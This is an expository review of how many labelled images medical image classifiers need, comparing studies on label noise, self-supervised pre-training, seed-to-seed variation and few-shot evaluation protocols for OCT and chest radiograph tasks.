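The study's headline estimate, that 10%, 15% and 20% of wrong labels require about 4, 9 and 14 times as many images, comes from the averages. The individual entries can only be 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 because the researchers tested only those multiples. A network that needed 2.1 times as many images would therefore count as needing four times as many. Sixteen times is the whole dataset, so the researchers could not measure a greater need. At 10% wrong labels, the number of images the networks needed ranged from no extra to eight times as many, and each entry depends on small differences in accuracy on 100 test images.

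VGG16 appears the most robust in this table, but this may be partly because its target was lower. Each network had to match its own accuracy on 345 clean images, and ResNet34 and ResNet50 did slightly better than the others at that size. When Miladinović and colleagues compared accuracies directly, these two were the most robust to wrong labels, maintaining their performance with up to 15% label errors when the training set was larger than 1,381 images.

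Even allowing for the coarse steps, wrong labels increase the number of images needed by more than simple dilution would predict. If 10% of the labels in each of two equal groups are wrong, the difference between the group averages shrinks to 80% of its true size. Random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of images, so making up for the loss takes 1 / 0.8², or about 1.6 times as many images. The same calculation gives 2.0 times for 15% and 2.8 times for 20%. A likely reason for the higher figures is that networks with millions of weights can memorise the wrong labels, which does more harm than diluting an average.

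These figures do not extend to a few dozen images, because the researchers added errors only at training-set sizes where training on correct labels had exceeded 90%. With 21 images, a 10% error rate means two wrong labels, and the damage would depend heavily on which two. Real mistakes also differ from random ones, and Miladinović and colleagues acknowledge that they may follow more complex patterns. Experts rarely confuse a large macular hole with a healthy retina, but they disagree about faint drusen, and their errors are concentrated in the scans that are hardest to learn from.

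### Why 345 images and 20,000 images can both be right

The two headline numbers differ by a factor of nearly 60, partly because the studies used different criteria. Miladinović and colleagues looked for the point at which accuracy exceeds 90%, and Rokem and colleagues for the point at which it reaches 95% of their own maximum. Rokem and colleagues' network, which was trained from scratch, never exceeded 90% accuracy. They attributed this limit partly to the labels, because every slice from an AMD patient counted as diseased, although some may show little sign of disease. In Trieste, two specialists had examined every image. Fine-tuning probably helped as well, but the studies differ in too many other ways to tell how much of the gap it explains.

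Pretrained weights and a few hundred images are not always enough. Alizadeh, Alenezi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Semi-Supervised Learning Methods*, fine-tuned EfficientNet-B0 to distinguish normal retinas, drusen and abnormal new blood vessels. They split the images by patient and tested on 3,235 of them. Accuracy was 87.1% with all 10,811 training images, 77.1% with a fifth of them and 54.8% with a twentieth, or about 540 images. Since 51% of the whole collection is normal, always answering "normal" would be nearly as accurate as the network trained on about 540 images. The Trieste networks had passed 90% with fewer images, but their task had only two classes and clearer cases, and some patients may have been in both the training and test sets.

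The same study shows why a learning curve needs repeated runs. Accuracy was 88.4% with 70% of the training images, higher than with all of them. Removing images may have helped by chance, or the run on the full set may have scored slightly low by chance. Alizadeh and colleagues report no spread over repeated runs, so readers cannot tell which happened. The drop to 54.8% is far too large for test-sampling error to explain, but a different sample of 540 images might have given a noticeably different accuracy.

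A network's design can also affect how many training scans it needs. *Automated identification of clinical features from sparsely annotated 3-dimensional medical imaging* describes SLIVER-net, a network built for whole OCT volumes. Trained on 200 volumes, it reached a mean AUC of 0.89 (interval 0.86 to 0.92), while a standard three-dimensional network reached only 0.81 with all 1,202. With 400 volumes, SLIVER-net reached 0.93, which was not significantly different from its best result. A hospital therefore can't determine how many scans it needs from a learning curve for a different network and disease.

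Learning curves are also scarce in the wider OCT literature. *Optimizing Ocular Pathology Classification with CNNs and OCT Imaging* (Hauri-Rosales, Pérez and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies that classified three common retinal conditions. It states that most studies emphasised their best outcomes, obtained with optimal settings and plenty of data, but it gives no count, so it cannot show how often authors report only their best run. The number of studies reviewed is also unclear, because the abstract mentions 295 papers while the selection procedure starts from 670 records and ends with 55 included studies.

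Hauri-Rosales and colleagues then plotted their own curve for the Kermany OCT images, using 12 training set sizes from 1% to 100% of the data. They report that a fine-tuned network called OpticNet reached 99% accuracy with 4,174 images. But OpticNet had been pretrained on the Kermany collection, so it had probably already learned from many of the images left out of the smaller sets. The researchers also took only one random sample at each size and used it for every network, which makes the networks easier to compare but doesn't show how much the curve would change with a different sample.

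## Pneumonia and OCT classifiers trained thirty times and five times

Hospitals with few labelled images often have many unlabelled ones, because scanners produce images faster than experts can grade them. Self-supervised learning uses the unlabelled images to train most of a network before it needs any labels. *Comparative analysis of supervised and self-supervised learning* (Espis, Marzi and Diciotti, 2025) compared this approach with supervised learning on chest radiographs and retinal OCT scans, drawing new training images for every run. Supervised learning usually gave the higher AUC, even with only about 61 labelled radiographs. Self-supervised learning did better only on OCT with about 335 labelled scans, 1% of the total. The results of all the methods varied considerably from run to run.

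### How the three methods learn

Espis and colleagues trained every network in two stages, starting from random weights. Pre-training set most of the network's weights. The researchers then froze those weights and trained a new final layer on the labelled images.

In supervised learning, pre-training also uses the labels. The researchers used ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network that turns each image into 512 numbers, called features. Two further layers turned the features into a score, and the loss gave more weight to errors on the rarer class. After pre-training, the researchers replaced these two layers with a single new one. Developers normally train a supervised network in one stage, but the extra stage put all the methods through the same steps. Espis, Marzi and Diciotti showed in *Self-supervised and supervised learning in medical imaging classification* (2025), using the same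 datasets, that adding this stage can change how well a supervised network performs. If a study gives only the self-supervised networks a second stage, its comparison therefore partly measures the effect of that stage.

VICReg is a self-supervised method that trains the same ResNet-34 without labels. It makes two altered copies of each image by shifting, rotating and rescaling it, changing the contrast and adding noise. It then trains the network to give both copies similar outputs. A network could achieve this trivially by giving every image the same output, so the loss has three parts:

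loss = 25 · s(Z, Z′) + 25 · [v(Z) + v(Z′)] + [c(Z) + c(Z′)]

Z and Z′ are the outputs for the two sets of copies in a batch of 256 images. The term s is the average squared distance between the outputs for two copies of the same image. The term v grows when the outputs differ too little across the batch, and c grows when different parts of the output vary together. If every image had the same output, s and c would be zero, but v would be large.

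The masked autoencoder learns by dividing a scan of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches, hiding 147 of them and reconstructing the scan from the other 49. The loss is the average squared difference between the reconstructed and original pixels. To fill in a hidden piece of retina, the network has to learn how the retinal layers normally continue. This method used a vision transformer, which relates patches to one another instead of sliding filters across the image. Transformers tend to do worse than convolutional networks on small datasets, so the researchers used the masked autoencoder only for OCT. Any difference between the masked autoencoder and the other two methods may come from the network as well as from the training method.

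### Sixty-one radiographs and 335 scans

The images came from PneumoniaMNIST and OCTMNIST, at 224 by 224 pixels. For OCT, Espis and colleagues kept only the normal scans and those with abnormal new blood vessels, which makes the task easier than separating all four classes. They trained with 100%, 10% and 5% of the labels, and for OCT also with 1%. At each level they used five class mixes, with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% healthy images.

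| Share of labels | Labelled radiographs | Healthy ones in the 10% mix | Labelled OCT scans | Healthy ones in the 10% mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,214 | 121 | 33,484 | 3,348 |
| 10% | 121 | 12 | 3,348 | 335 |
| 5% | 61 | 6 | 1,674 | 167 |
| 1% | not tested | not tested | 335 | 33 |

Training every combination with 30 seeds for radiographs and five for OCT produced 900 pneumonia classifiers and 300 OCT classifiers. When the labels were reduced to 61, supervised learning used the same 61 radiographs in both stages, while VICReg pre-trained on all 1,214 and used the labels only for the final layer.

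Miladinović and colleagues used 614 labelled validation images even when they trained on only 21. Espis and colleagues instead kept the pre-training weights with the lowest training loss, which requires no extra labels and is closer to what a clinic with 61 labelled images could do. But a low loss on 61 images may only mean that the network has memorised them.

For each run, the researchers built a new test set by sampling with replacement from the official validation and test images, then removed images from the larger class until the two classes were the same size. The test sets averaged 752 radiographs and 7,872 OCT scans. About 95% of the OCT images available for testing came from the validation part of OCTMNIST. Espis and colleagues state that the official split keeps each patient's images together, but Yang and colleagues don't specify this for the validation part. If some patients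 had images in both the training and test sets, the results would exaggerate the benefit of more labels, as may have happened in the Trieste study.

### Why 1% of the OCT labels was different

Espis and colleagues attribute the OCT exception to the number of images available for pre-training. This is plausible because the number of labels alone can't explain the exception. Supervised learning did better than VICReg with 61 labelled radiographs and worse with 335 labelled OCT scans, but VICReg pre-training used about 28 times as many OCT scans as radiographs.

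The ratio of all images to labelled ones could also explain the result. With 5% of the images labelled, both datasets had 20 images per label, and supervised learning did better in both. The researchers tested 1% labelling, or 100 images per label, only on OCT. Training on 1,214 randomly chosen OCT scans, 12 of them labelled, would keep the 100-to-1 ratio but remove the advantage of a large dataset. If self-supervised learning still did better, the ratio would be the more likely explanation.

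The training schedule may also have put supervised learning at a disadvantage. Because the OCT set was so large, the researchers limited supervised and VICReg pre-training to 50 passes through the data, compared with up to 1,000 for radiographs. With 1% of the labels, there were 335 labelled scans, and one pass through them in batches of 256 takes at most two updates. If the 50-pass limit also applied to this subset, supervised pre-training had at most 100 updates. VICReg, which used all 33,484 scans, had about 6,500, and the masked autoencoder, limited to 300 passes, had up to about 39,000. Even with only 61 radiographs, supervised pre-training had between 500 and 1,000 updates. Rokem and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every run 75,000 updates, whatever the size of the training set.

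A network that has had only 100 updates from random weights may be undertrained, so supervised learning might have done better with the same 335 labels and a longer schedule. Testing this would have taken little compute. The limits on training the final layer were also unequal, at 20 passes for supervised learning and VICReg and 80 for the masked autoencoder. This may partly explain why the masked autoencoder did better than VICReg when labels were few.

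### Too few healthy images

Class imbalance matters for small datasets because the rarer class can shrink to a handful of images. When only 10% of the 61 labelled radiographs were healthy, the training set had just six healthy images. Espis and colleagues found that all the methods lost the most AUC when healthy images were rare. The loss was smaller in the opposite mix, with six pneumonia images and 55 healthy ones, so the small number of images in one class does not fully explain it. The researchers suggest that healthy people vary more than patients with the same disease, and that a network needs more examples to learn this variety. They did not measure this, but the suggestion is useful in practice because hospitals can usually collect healthy images more easily than diseased ones.

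The most uneven mix reduced AUC more for self-supervised learning than for supervised learning, particularly for pneumonia. One likely reason is the weighted loss, which in the 10% mix gives each healthy image nine times the weight of a diseased one. Supervised learning benefits from this weighting in both stages, but VICReg can't use it in pre-training because that stage doesn't use labels. Earlier research that Espis and colleagues cite also found that VICReg and similar methods tend to sort images into groups of equal size, which suits balanced data.

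The evidence from other data is mixed. Espis and colleagues describe an experiment on everyday photographs in which imbalance harmed self-supervised learning less than supervised learning. In another experiment they describe, on lung nodules in CT scans, self-supervised pre-training helped with the rare class but did worse than no pre-training when the imbalance was extreme.

### What changed with each seed

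The seed in this study determined the starting weights, the order of the images, which training images the researchers drew and which test images they sampled, so the spread across runs combines variation from all of these.

The Hanley–McNeil formula can estimate how much of the variation comes from the test images. For an AUC of 0.90 with 376 images of each class, it gives a standard error of 0.012. Resampling the test images alone would therefore produce a 95% range about 0.05 wide, and a clearly wider range must come partly from training. If the total standard deviation were 0.03, removing the test images' contribution would leave 0.028, so most of the variation would come from the selection of training images and the random choices in training. Every run changed both, so their separate shares are unknown.

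How much the training images differed between runs depended on the class mix and the number of labels. In *A Self Supervised Learning Framework for Imbalanced Medical Imaging Datasets*, Sharma, Kodi and Padmanabhan (2026) calculated that healthy images make up 25.8% of PneumoniaMNIST's training part (1,214 of 4,708). A training set of 1,214 images that is 90% healthy needs 1,093 healthy images. Assuming that the researchers drew without replacement, any two such sets share about 90% of their healthy images, so results will vary less across runs than if each run had used new patients. In the balanced mix, two full training sets share about a third of their images, while two sets of 61 labelled radiographs share about one image on average. The runs with 61 labels are therefore a good approximation of 30 teams each labelling their own small sample from the same hospital.

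For the radiographs, Espis and colleagues report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the AUC over 30 runs. With so few values, the 2.5th percentile falls between the lowest and second-lowest AUC, so two runs determine each end of the range. A new run would fall inside the range about 89% of the time, rather than the nominal 95%. All 30 test sets also came from the same 1,148 images, so the range leaves out part of the test-sampling error.

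VICReg varied the most between seeds, which the researchers consider a concern for clinical use, where consistency is crucial. Part of the variation may arise because VICReg's loss compares whichever images are in the same batch. A set of 1,214 radiographs fills fewer than five batches of 256, and VICReg generally works better with larger batches.

### How many seeds are enough

Espis and colleagues used only five seeds for OCT because they expected less variation in the larger dataset and because each seed needed a lot of computation. For a single method, running one seed across all label levels and class mixes took about 10 days on a high-end graphics processor. It is reasonable to expect less variation with 33,484 labels, but not with 335, because supervised learning then has only a small training set.

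The number of runs needed depends on what the researchers want to know. This table assumes normally distributed results, except in the last column.

| Runs | 95% margin for the mean, in standard deviations | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the measured one | Chance that the next run falls between the lowest and highest so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±1.24 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 67% |
| 10 | ±0.72 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 82% |
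| 30 | ±0.37 | 0.80 to 1.34 | 94% |
| 100 | ±0.20 | 0.88 to 1.16 | 98% |

Five runs can show that one method is better on average if the gap is large. If the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of 0.04 across runs, the 95% margin of error for the average difference is ±0.05 with five runs and ±0.015 with 30. Espis and colleagues describe the gap at 1% of the OCT labels as considerable, so its direction is probably right. Five runs give very little information about how unreliable each method is.

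Five runs are even less suited to finding rare failures. If one training run in 20 fails badly, five runs have a 23% chance of including at least one such failure, and 30 runs have a 79% chance. It takes 45 runs to reach 90%.

The researchers could have done more runs with 335 labelled scans, where more runs were most needed. Supervised training on so few scans is quick, and the larger training sets took up most of the 10 days. For the self-supervised methods, they could have reused each pre-trained network with 30 different draws of 335 labelled scans, because training one final layer on frozen features takes little time. This would have shown how much the choice of labelled images matters, although measuring the variation from pre-training would still require more pre-training runs.

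The number of runs also limits the significance tests. Espis and colleagues compared the methods run by run, with a paired t-test when the results were normally distributed and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test when they weren't. They applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. If the correction covers the 15 combinations of label level and class mix for radiographs, the average difference between two methods is significant when it is at least 0.58 times the standard deviation of the differences across the 30 runs. With five runs and 60 comparisons, as for three methods on OCT, the average would have to be about four times the standard deviation. The Wilcoxon test can't give a p-value below 0.0625 with five pairs, even before the correction. Espis and colleagues mark significant differences only in their graphs for the datasets with 30 runs.

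A method that is significantly better on average can still produce the worse classifier in a single run. If its average advantage is 0.02 in AUC and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.03, then 30 runs give a p-value of about 0.001, which remains significant after correcting for 15 comparisons. But a clinic that trained each method once would get a higher AUC from the worse method about a quarter of the time.

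### Why other studies favour self-supervised learning

*Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (Bundele, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2025) reached a different overall result, with self-supervised learning outperforming supervised learning on seven of 11 MedMNIST datasets when both started from random weights. The study tested eight self-supervised methods, and if it compared the best of them with a single supervised network, the count is biased in favour of self-supervised learning.

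When Bundele and colleagues cut the labels for PneumoniaMNIST from 4,708 to 47, the accuracy of ResNet-50 changed very little for the five self-supervised methods they list, from a loss of 0.45 percentage points to a gain of 3.07. When they cut the labels for OCT from 97,477 to about 975, the changes ranged from a loss of 9.24 points to a gain of 2.24. Removing 99% of the labels should not make a classifier better, so the gains probably reflect chance or the choice of settings. Accuracy also depends on the threshold, and pneumonia is more common in the training part of PneumoniaMNIST than in its test set.

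Bundele and colleagues had two advantages over Espis and colleagues. They could pre-train on all 4,708 radiographs instead of 1,214, and they searched for good settings. According to their preprint, *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024), they tried 12 combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) for pre-training and nine for the final layer. They chose among them by performance on the validation set of 524 labelled radiographs, so when they trained on 47 labels, they had 11 times as many labels for choosing settings as for training.

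Espis and colleagues took their settings from earlier studies. They acknowledge that self-supervised learning, which has more settings to adjust, might have gained more from tuning, but note that tuning on a small dataset can overfit the validation images. *Systematic Comparison of Semi-supervised and Self-supervised Learning* (Huang and Jiang, 2024) tested 13 methods on four medical datasets and found that tuning was effective. The most reliable gains came from MixMatch, a semi-supervised method, meaning it learns from labelled and unlabelled images at the same time.

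Melnychuk, Faerman and colleagues (2020), in *Matching the Clinical Reality*, had already tried MixMatch and a similar method, FixMatch, on the Kermany OCT images. With 10 labelled scans in each of four classes and more than 80,000 unlabelled ones, FixMatch reached 86% accuracy and MixMatch 83%, while fine-tuning a network pre-trained on ImageNet reached only 59%. Each of these figures is the best of several runs with different settings. With 25 labelled scans per class, FixMatch's best accuracy fell to 83%, which Melnychuk and colleagues attribute mainly to too little training. Training FixMatch on 40 labels took more than five days, compared with 10 minutes for fine-tuning.

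Espis and colleagues pre-trained only on the dataset they wanted to classify, and for this reason they call their findings a conservative estimate. Pre-training on unlabelled images from other sources may help more. They cite *Self-supervised pre-training with contrastive and masked autoencoder methods* (2023), which pre-trained models on 244,527 CT slices and then fine-tuned them on three other CT datasets, the smallest with 145 training images. All the pre-training methods gave significantly better results than starting from random weights.

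Espis and colleagues also did not try starting from ImageNet weights, which is a less demanding option. Bundele and colleagues found that these weights consistently improved their self-supervised networks, especially when labels were scarce. A clinic would probably start from pre-trained weights, so its results may vary less. Espis and colleagues did not test their classifiers in a clinical setting, and their test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the spread they measured does not include the effect of changing hospital or scanner.

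## One to sixteen labelled images per class: repeating the draw of training images

The smallest training sets that Espis and colleagues used had 61 radiographs. Few-shot studies use fewer images, usually between one and 16 labelled images per class. A K-shot classifier is one trained on K images per class. Training from scratch mostly fails at this size, so researchers start from networks already trained on other images, sometimes billions of them. This works well on average, but the result depends heavily on which few images the developer labels. On one set of chest radiographs, the accuracy of a single method ranged from 33.9% to 74.4% over 20 draws of training images.

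### Ten labelled eye photographs

In *Semi-Supervised Deep Learning for Abnormality Classification in Retinal Images*, Lecouat, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, in colour photographs of the back of the eye. They assigned 149 patients to training, 50 to validation and 50 to testing. When only 10 of the 149 training images had labels, a network pre-trained on everyday pictures reached a mean AUC of 0.858 over five runs (standard deviation 0.200). A ResNet-50 trained from scratch reached 0.568 (standard deviation 0.158).

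An AUC can't exceed 1, so at least one of the five runs must have scored 0.63 or less to produce a mean of 0.858 with such a large spread. For example, four runs at 0.947 and one at 0.50, the level of random guessing, would give these figures. The mean may therefore not be close to the AUC of any of the five networks.

With 20 labelled images, the pre-trained network's mean AUC was 0.982, with a standard deviation of only 0.008. The mix of classes may explain part of this sudden improvement. About a third of the patients had retinopathy, and the researchers picked the labelled images at random, so a draw of 10 images has roughly a one in nine chance of including at most one diseased eye. For a draw of 20, that chance is below 1%. With five draws of 10 images, the chance that at least one includes so few diseased eyes is about 45%.

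### Sixteen pre-trained models on 19 datasets

*Navigating Data Scarcity using Foundation Models* (Woerner and Baumgartner, 2024) compared 16 pre-trained models on 19 medical datasets. A foundation model is a large network trained on a very broad collection of data and usable for many purposes. Several of the 16 are CLIP models, which are trained to match images with their captions. BiomedCLIP was trained on 15 million captioned figures from medical articles, and CLIP-ViT-H on 2 billion captioned images from the internet.

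For each dataset and training size, the researchers built 100 tasks. Each task had between one and 30 labelled images per class for training and another 10 per class for testing, and no patient had images in both sets. For most models, they used linear probing, which freezes the network and trains only a new final layer. They fine-tuned all the weights only in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, because fine-tuning the largest models takes more computing power than most clinics have. They averaged the AUC over the 100 tasks, then combined the averages from different datasets with a harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra weight.

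BiomedCLIP performed best with up to five images per class and CLIP-ViT-H from seven upwards, although the two were about level until ten. An ordinary fine-tuned ResNet-18 started lower, but at 20 images per class it performed better than BiomedCLIP and came close to CLIP-ViT-H. The table gives the average AUCs for the radiograph and OCT datasets.

| Dataset | Images per class | BiomedCLIP | CLIP-ViT-H | Fine-tuned ResNet-18 |
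|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia in children | 1 | 0.920 | 0.834 | 0.889 |
| Pneumonia in children | 3 | 0.969 | 0.925 | 0.943 |
| Retinal OCT | 1 | 0.670 | 0.650 | 0.616 |
| Retinal OCT | 3 | 0.758 | 0.747 | 0.724 |
| Chest radiographs, many diseases | 1 | 0.576 | 0.543 | 0.538 |
| Chest radiographs, many diseases | 3 | 0.614 | 0.565 | 0.565 |
| All 19 datasets | 1 | 0.683 | 0.669 | 0.649 |
| All 19 datasets | 3 | 0.732 | 0.730 | 0.704 |

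AUC depends far more on the task than on the model. One labelled image per class was enough for an AUC of 0.92 on children's pneumonia, but on the chest radiographs with many diseases, even the best of these three models did little better than guessing.

Woerner and Baumgartner report only averages, so readers cannot tell how much the AUC varied from task to task. The spread would have been useful, but it would have overstated the effect of the training draw because each task also had its own small test set. With 10 test images in each of two classes, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.07 at an AUC of 0.92. Readers would have to subtract the variance due to the test set to see how much the choice of training images mattered.

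### Why one to three draws are too few

Many studies draw far fewer tasks than this. In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work for testing on usually three draws, and sometimes only one, and reporting the average without error bars. They call the result a "sampling lottery". To show this, they fine-tuned DINOv2-small, a model pre-trained on 142 million unlabelled pictures, to recognise types of land in satellite images. With one labelled image per class, its accuracy had a 95% range from under 50% to over 80%. Changing the seed that picks the images could therefore reverse the ranking of two methods.

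Medical imaging studies still sometimes run experiments only once. *Structured Output Regularization* (2025), which includes tests on retinopathy, colon and jaundice images, reports experiments run once, on a single seed. *3D Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection in Head Computed Tomography* (2025) states that few-shot quality depends largely on the sampled images, and therefore reports results from drawing new images and retraining five times.

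Luo and colleagues propose testing on 600 tasks per dataset and reporting a 95% confidence interval for the mean. They vary the number of classes from task to task, allow unequal numbers of images per class, and cap each class at 10 training images. They test every method on the same sequence of tasks.

Averaging over 600 tasks gives a precise mean, but readers have to calculate the spread between tasks themselves. DINOv2-small averaged 87.0% on the satellite images, with a 95% margin of error of 0.9 points. Multiplying 0.9 by the square root of 600 and dividing by 1.96 gives a standard deviation of about 11 points between tasks, some of it due to the varying number of classes. With only three tasks, the margin of error for the mean would be about 28 points.

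The second part of the proposal concerns training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The best settings differed between draws from the same dataset. Across ten one-image-per-class tasks, the best learning rate for the pre-trained layers varied 25-fold. On a single task, accuracy ranged from around 20% to more than 60% depending on the settings. A developer with one image per class has no images left for comparing settings and cannot use cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training images for checking.

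Luo and colleagues train a classifier with every combination of settings in a small grid and average the outputs as an ensemble, instead of choosing one combination. They find the centre of the grid using a different dataset. On the satellite images, the nine individual settings gave average accuracies from 42.5% to 71.0%, and the ensemble reached 70.2%. On aircraft photographs, where the settings hardly mattered, the ensemble reached 63.4%, slightly better than the best single setting.

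The ensemble protects against a bad choice of settings but not against a bad draw of training images, since all its members learn from the same few images. It also takes more computation, because the full grid for image-only models has 27 combinations and a clinic would have to train and run a network for each. None of the ten datasets in this benchmark is medical.

### Twenty draws with three seeds each

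In *Prompt-Anchored Residual Adaptation for Biomedical Vision-Language Models*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2026) repeated the draw of training images on 11 medical datasets, including chest radiographs and OCT. They started every method from BiomedCLIP.

They divide each dataset once, putting 30% of the images in a pool for training draws and 70% in a fixed test set. From the pool they make 20 draws at each size (1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 images per class). Every method gets the same 20 draws, so none is tested on harder draws than another. They run methods that involve random choices during training three times on each draw with different seeds, for a total of 60 runs per method at each size.

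The researchers then average the three seeds within each draw:

m(d) = [m(d, seed 1) + m(d, seed 2) + m(d, seed 3)] / 3

This leaves 20 values, one per draw, from which they calculate the mean, the standard deviation and the average of the four lowest. They call this last figure CVaR₂₀, a term from finance for the average of the worst 20% of outcomes.

Averaging the seeds first matters because three runs on the same images are not independent evidence about the effect of the draw. Suppose the standard deviation is 7 points between draws and 3 points between seeds. Treating the 60 runs as independent gives a standard error of 1.0 point for the mean, while using the 20 draw averages gives the correct figure of 1.6 points. This design is close to the crossed experiment that would have answered the question in the study by Rokem and colleagues. A clinic that trains once gets the result of one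 seed rather than an average of three, so its worst cases will be slightly worse than the published ones.

An invented example shows what the worst-four average adds. Three methods have the following accuracies, in per cent, over 20 draws, with each draw's accuracy averaged over seeds.

| Method | Four lowest draws | Twelve middle draws | Four highest draws | Mean | Standard deviation | Worst-four average |
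|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 each | 75 each | 80 each | 75 | 3.2 | 70 |
| B | 55 each | 80 each | 80 each | 75 | 10 | 55 |
| C | 70 each | 70 each | 95 each | 75 | 10 | 70 |

All three have the same mean. A clinic using B would get 80% in four draws out of five and 55% in the other. The standard deviation distinguishes A from B but not B from C, because it treats unusually good draws the same as unusually bad ones. Only the worst-four average shows that B sometimes fails badly and C doesn't.

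In the results of Kang and colleagues, the existing methods TAMP and LP++ also had nearly the same mean accuracy over the 11 datasets with one image per class, 54.5% and 54.0%. Their worst-four averages were 53.5% and 43.7%. BiomedCLIP reached 54.4% with no labelled images, by comparing each test image with written descriptions of the classes (zero-shot classification). TAMP was steady with one image per class because the labelled images barely changed its predictions. With two per class, the images had more effect, and its worst-four average fell to 46.4%.

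For these averages, the worst-four score adds little to the mean and standard deviation. If results follow a bell curve, the four lowest of 20 average about 1.4 standard deviations below the mean. For LP++ with one image per class, this gives 44.0%, close to the observed 43.7%. The score would be more informative for a method like B, but averaging over 11 datasets may hide such cases. The worst-four score is also less precise than the mean, with a standard error about one and a half times as large when results follow a bell curve.

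The draws are not always independent. With 16 images in each of four classes, 20 draws of chest radiographs need 1,280 images, and the pool has 6,351. The draws of breast ultrasound images need 960, but the pool has only 234, so each image appears in about four draws on average.

### Radiographs and OCT scans in the 20-draw protocol

CoOp's accuracy in sorting chest radiographs into four classes, one of them COVID-19, ranged from 33.9% to 74.4% across 20 draws of training images. CoOp keeps BiomedCLIP frozen and adjusts the prompt vectors that BiomedCLIP compares with images. On the same draws, the lowest and highest accuracies of BiomedCoOp, a related method, were 17.3 points apart. Test-sampling error can explain almost none of this variation, because all the classifiers were tested on the same 14,814 images, which give a standard error of about 0.4 points.

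Kang and colleagues also propose a method of their own, PARA. It combines a prediction from the written class descriptions with one learned from the labelled images:

score = text score + η × (image score − text score)

The weight η lies between 0 and 0.9. It rises when the labelled images of a class resemble one another and differ from what the model predicted from the description. With one image per class, η can't exceed 0.6, which limits the influence of an unusual image. Using the image prediction alone lowered the mean accuracy by 2.0 points and the worst-four average by 4.7, so the combination helped most in bad draws.

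The next table gives the mean followed by the worst-four average for selected methods, in per cent, with each figure averaged over the five training sizes. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The study does not report AUC.

| Method | COVID-19 accuracy | COVID-19 macro-F1 | OCT accuracy | OCT macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, no labelled images | 66.5 | 49.8 | 72.1 | 47.7 |
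| LP++ | 70.0 / 60.9 | 64.6 / 57.7 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 51.3 / 44.2 |
| TAMP | 69.5 / 64.8 | 62.2 / 58.4 | 64.1 / 55.0 | 51.5 / 45.9 |
| BiomedCoOp | 73.8 / 70.3 | 64.8 / 60.8 | 67.0 / 61.1 | 52.9 / 48.6 |
| PARA | 75.5 / 71.8 | 67.3 / 62.2 | 76.0 / 71.7 | 59.4 / 54.6 |

On OCT, 11 of the 13 methods that learned from labelled images were less accurate than BiomedCLIP used without labelled images. By macro-F1, only three of them were worse. The two measures probably differ because the training draws contained equal numbers of images from each class, while the test set did not. Learning from balanced draws improved results on the rare classes but worsened them on the common ones, which count most towards accuracy.

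Among the methods that learned from labelled images, PARA had the best mean and worst-four average on both datasets. Its worst-four accuracy on OCT was slightly below the 72.1% that BiomedCLIP reached without any labelled images. PARA does less well when the written descriptions do not identify the classes well. On microscope images of bowel tissue, the descriptions alone gave 30.4% accuracy. The image prediction alone averaged 75.3%, and combining the two reduced accuracy to 67.0%. Over all 11 datasets, PARA's lead over BiomedCoOp in mean accuracy was not statistically significant.

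The researchers split the images without regard to patients, so one patient's images can appear in both the training and test sets. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) warns against this for another OCT collection, in which 820 patients supplied 2,064 images. The effect on the Kermany OCT results is probably small, because even the largest training draw has only 64 images. At about 20 images per patient, the patients in that draw account for only around 1% of the test set, or a few per cent if the draws favour patients with many scans.

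### Labelled images that nobody counts

A study that trains on 10 labelled images can still use many more to choose its settings. Lecouat and colleagues chose settings for their own method using 50 labelled validation images, five times the number used for training in their 10-image experiment. Miladinović and colleagues used 614 validation scans for the same purpose.

Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025), in *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, give another example, using chest radiographs. They trained on as few as five positive and 25 negative images for each of 21 findings, repeating the training 10 times at every size. But they set aside 10% of all the data for validation, which they used to decide when to stop training and which version of the model to keep. A finding with enough cases for their largest training size of 1,000 positives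 must have had at least 125 positive and 625 negative validation images.

Woerner and Baumgartner chose their settings for each model and training size on a separate set of few-shot tasks, which also takes labels that a clinic wouldn't have. This may have given them only a modest advantage, because nearly the same settings suited all the models and a clinic could copy them. The benefit can differ greatly between datasets. Picking the best of nine settings instead of an average one raised accuracy by 11 points on the satellite images and by half a point on the aircraft images.

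Silva-Rodríguez, Shakeri and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot, Now for Real*, used no validation set and fixed the settings in advance for all datasets. They also found that a small number of extra labelled images improved the classifier more when added to the training set than when used to choose settings.

### Draws that follow the real mix of patients

Most few-shot experiments give every class the same number of training images, but a hospital that labels images from its next 16 patients can't control how many show each disease. In a four-class problem, 16 images would be four per class if the classes were balanced, but a disease that affects 5% of patients has a 44% chance of being absent from such a sample. With four images in total, the chance is 81%.

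Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues measured how much this lowers performance by comparing three kinds of draw. The standard draw was balanced across classes, the realistic draw followed the class frequencies in the full training data, and the relaxed draw did the same but guaranteed at least one image per class. They averaged the results over 20 draws. For chest radiographs, they used a model pre-trained on images and reports, and scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies.

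With an average of four images per class, a simple linear probe scored 41.9% on balanced draws, 38.0% on relaxed ones and 37.7% on realistic ones, so guaranteeing one image per class recovered little of the loss. All the methods still scored higher than the 31.8% that the model reached without labelled images. On colour photographs of the retina, several methods did not score higher than the model without labelled images. LP++, for example, fell from 61.0% to 54.9%, below the model's 56.8%.

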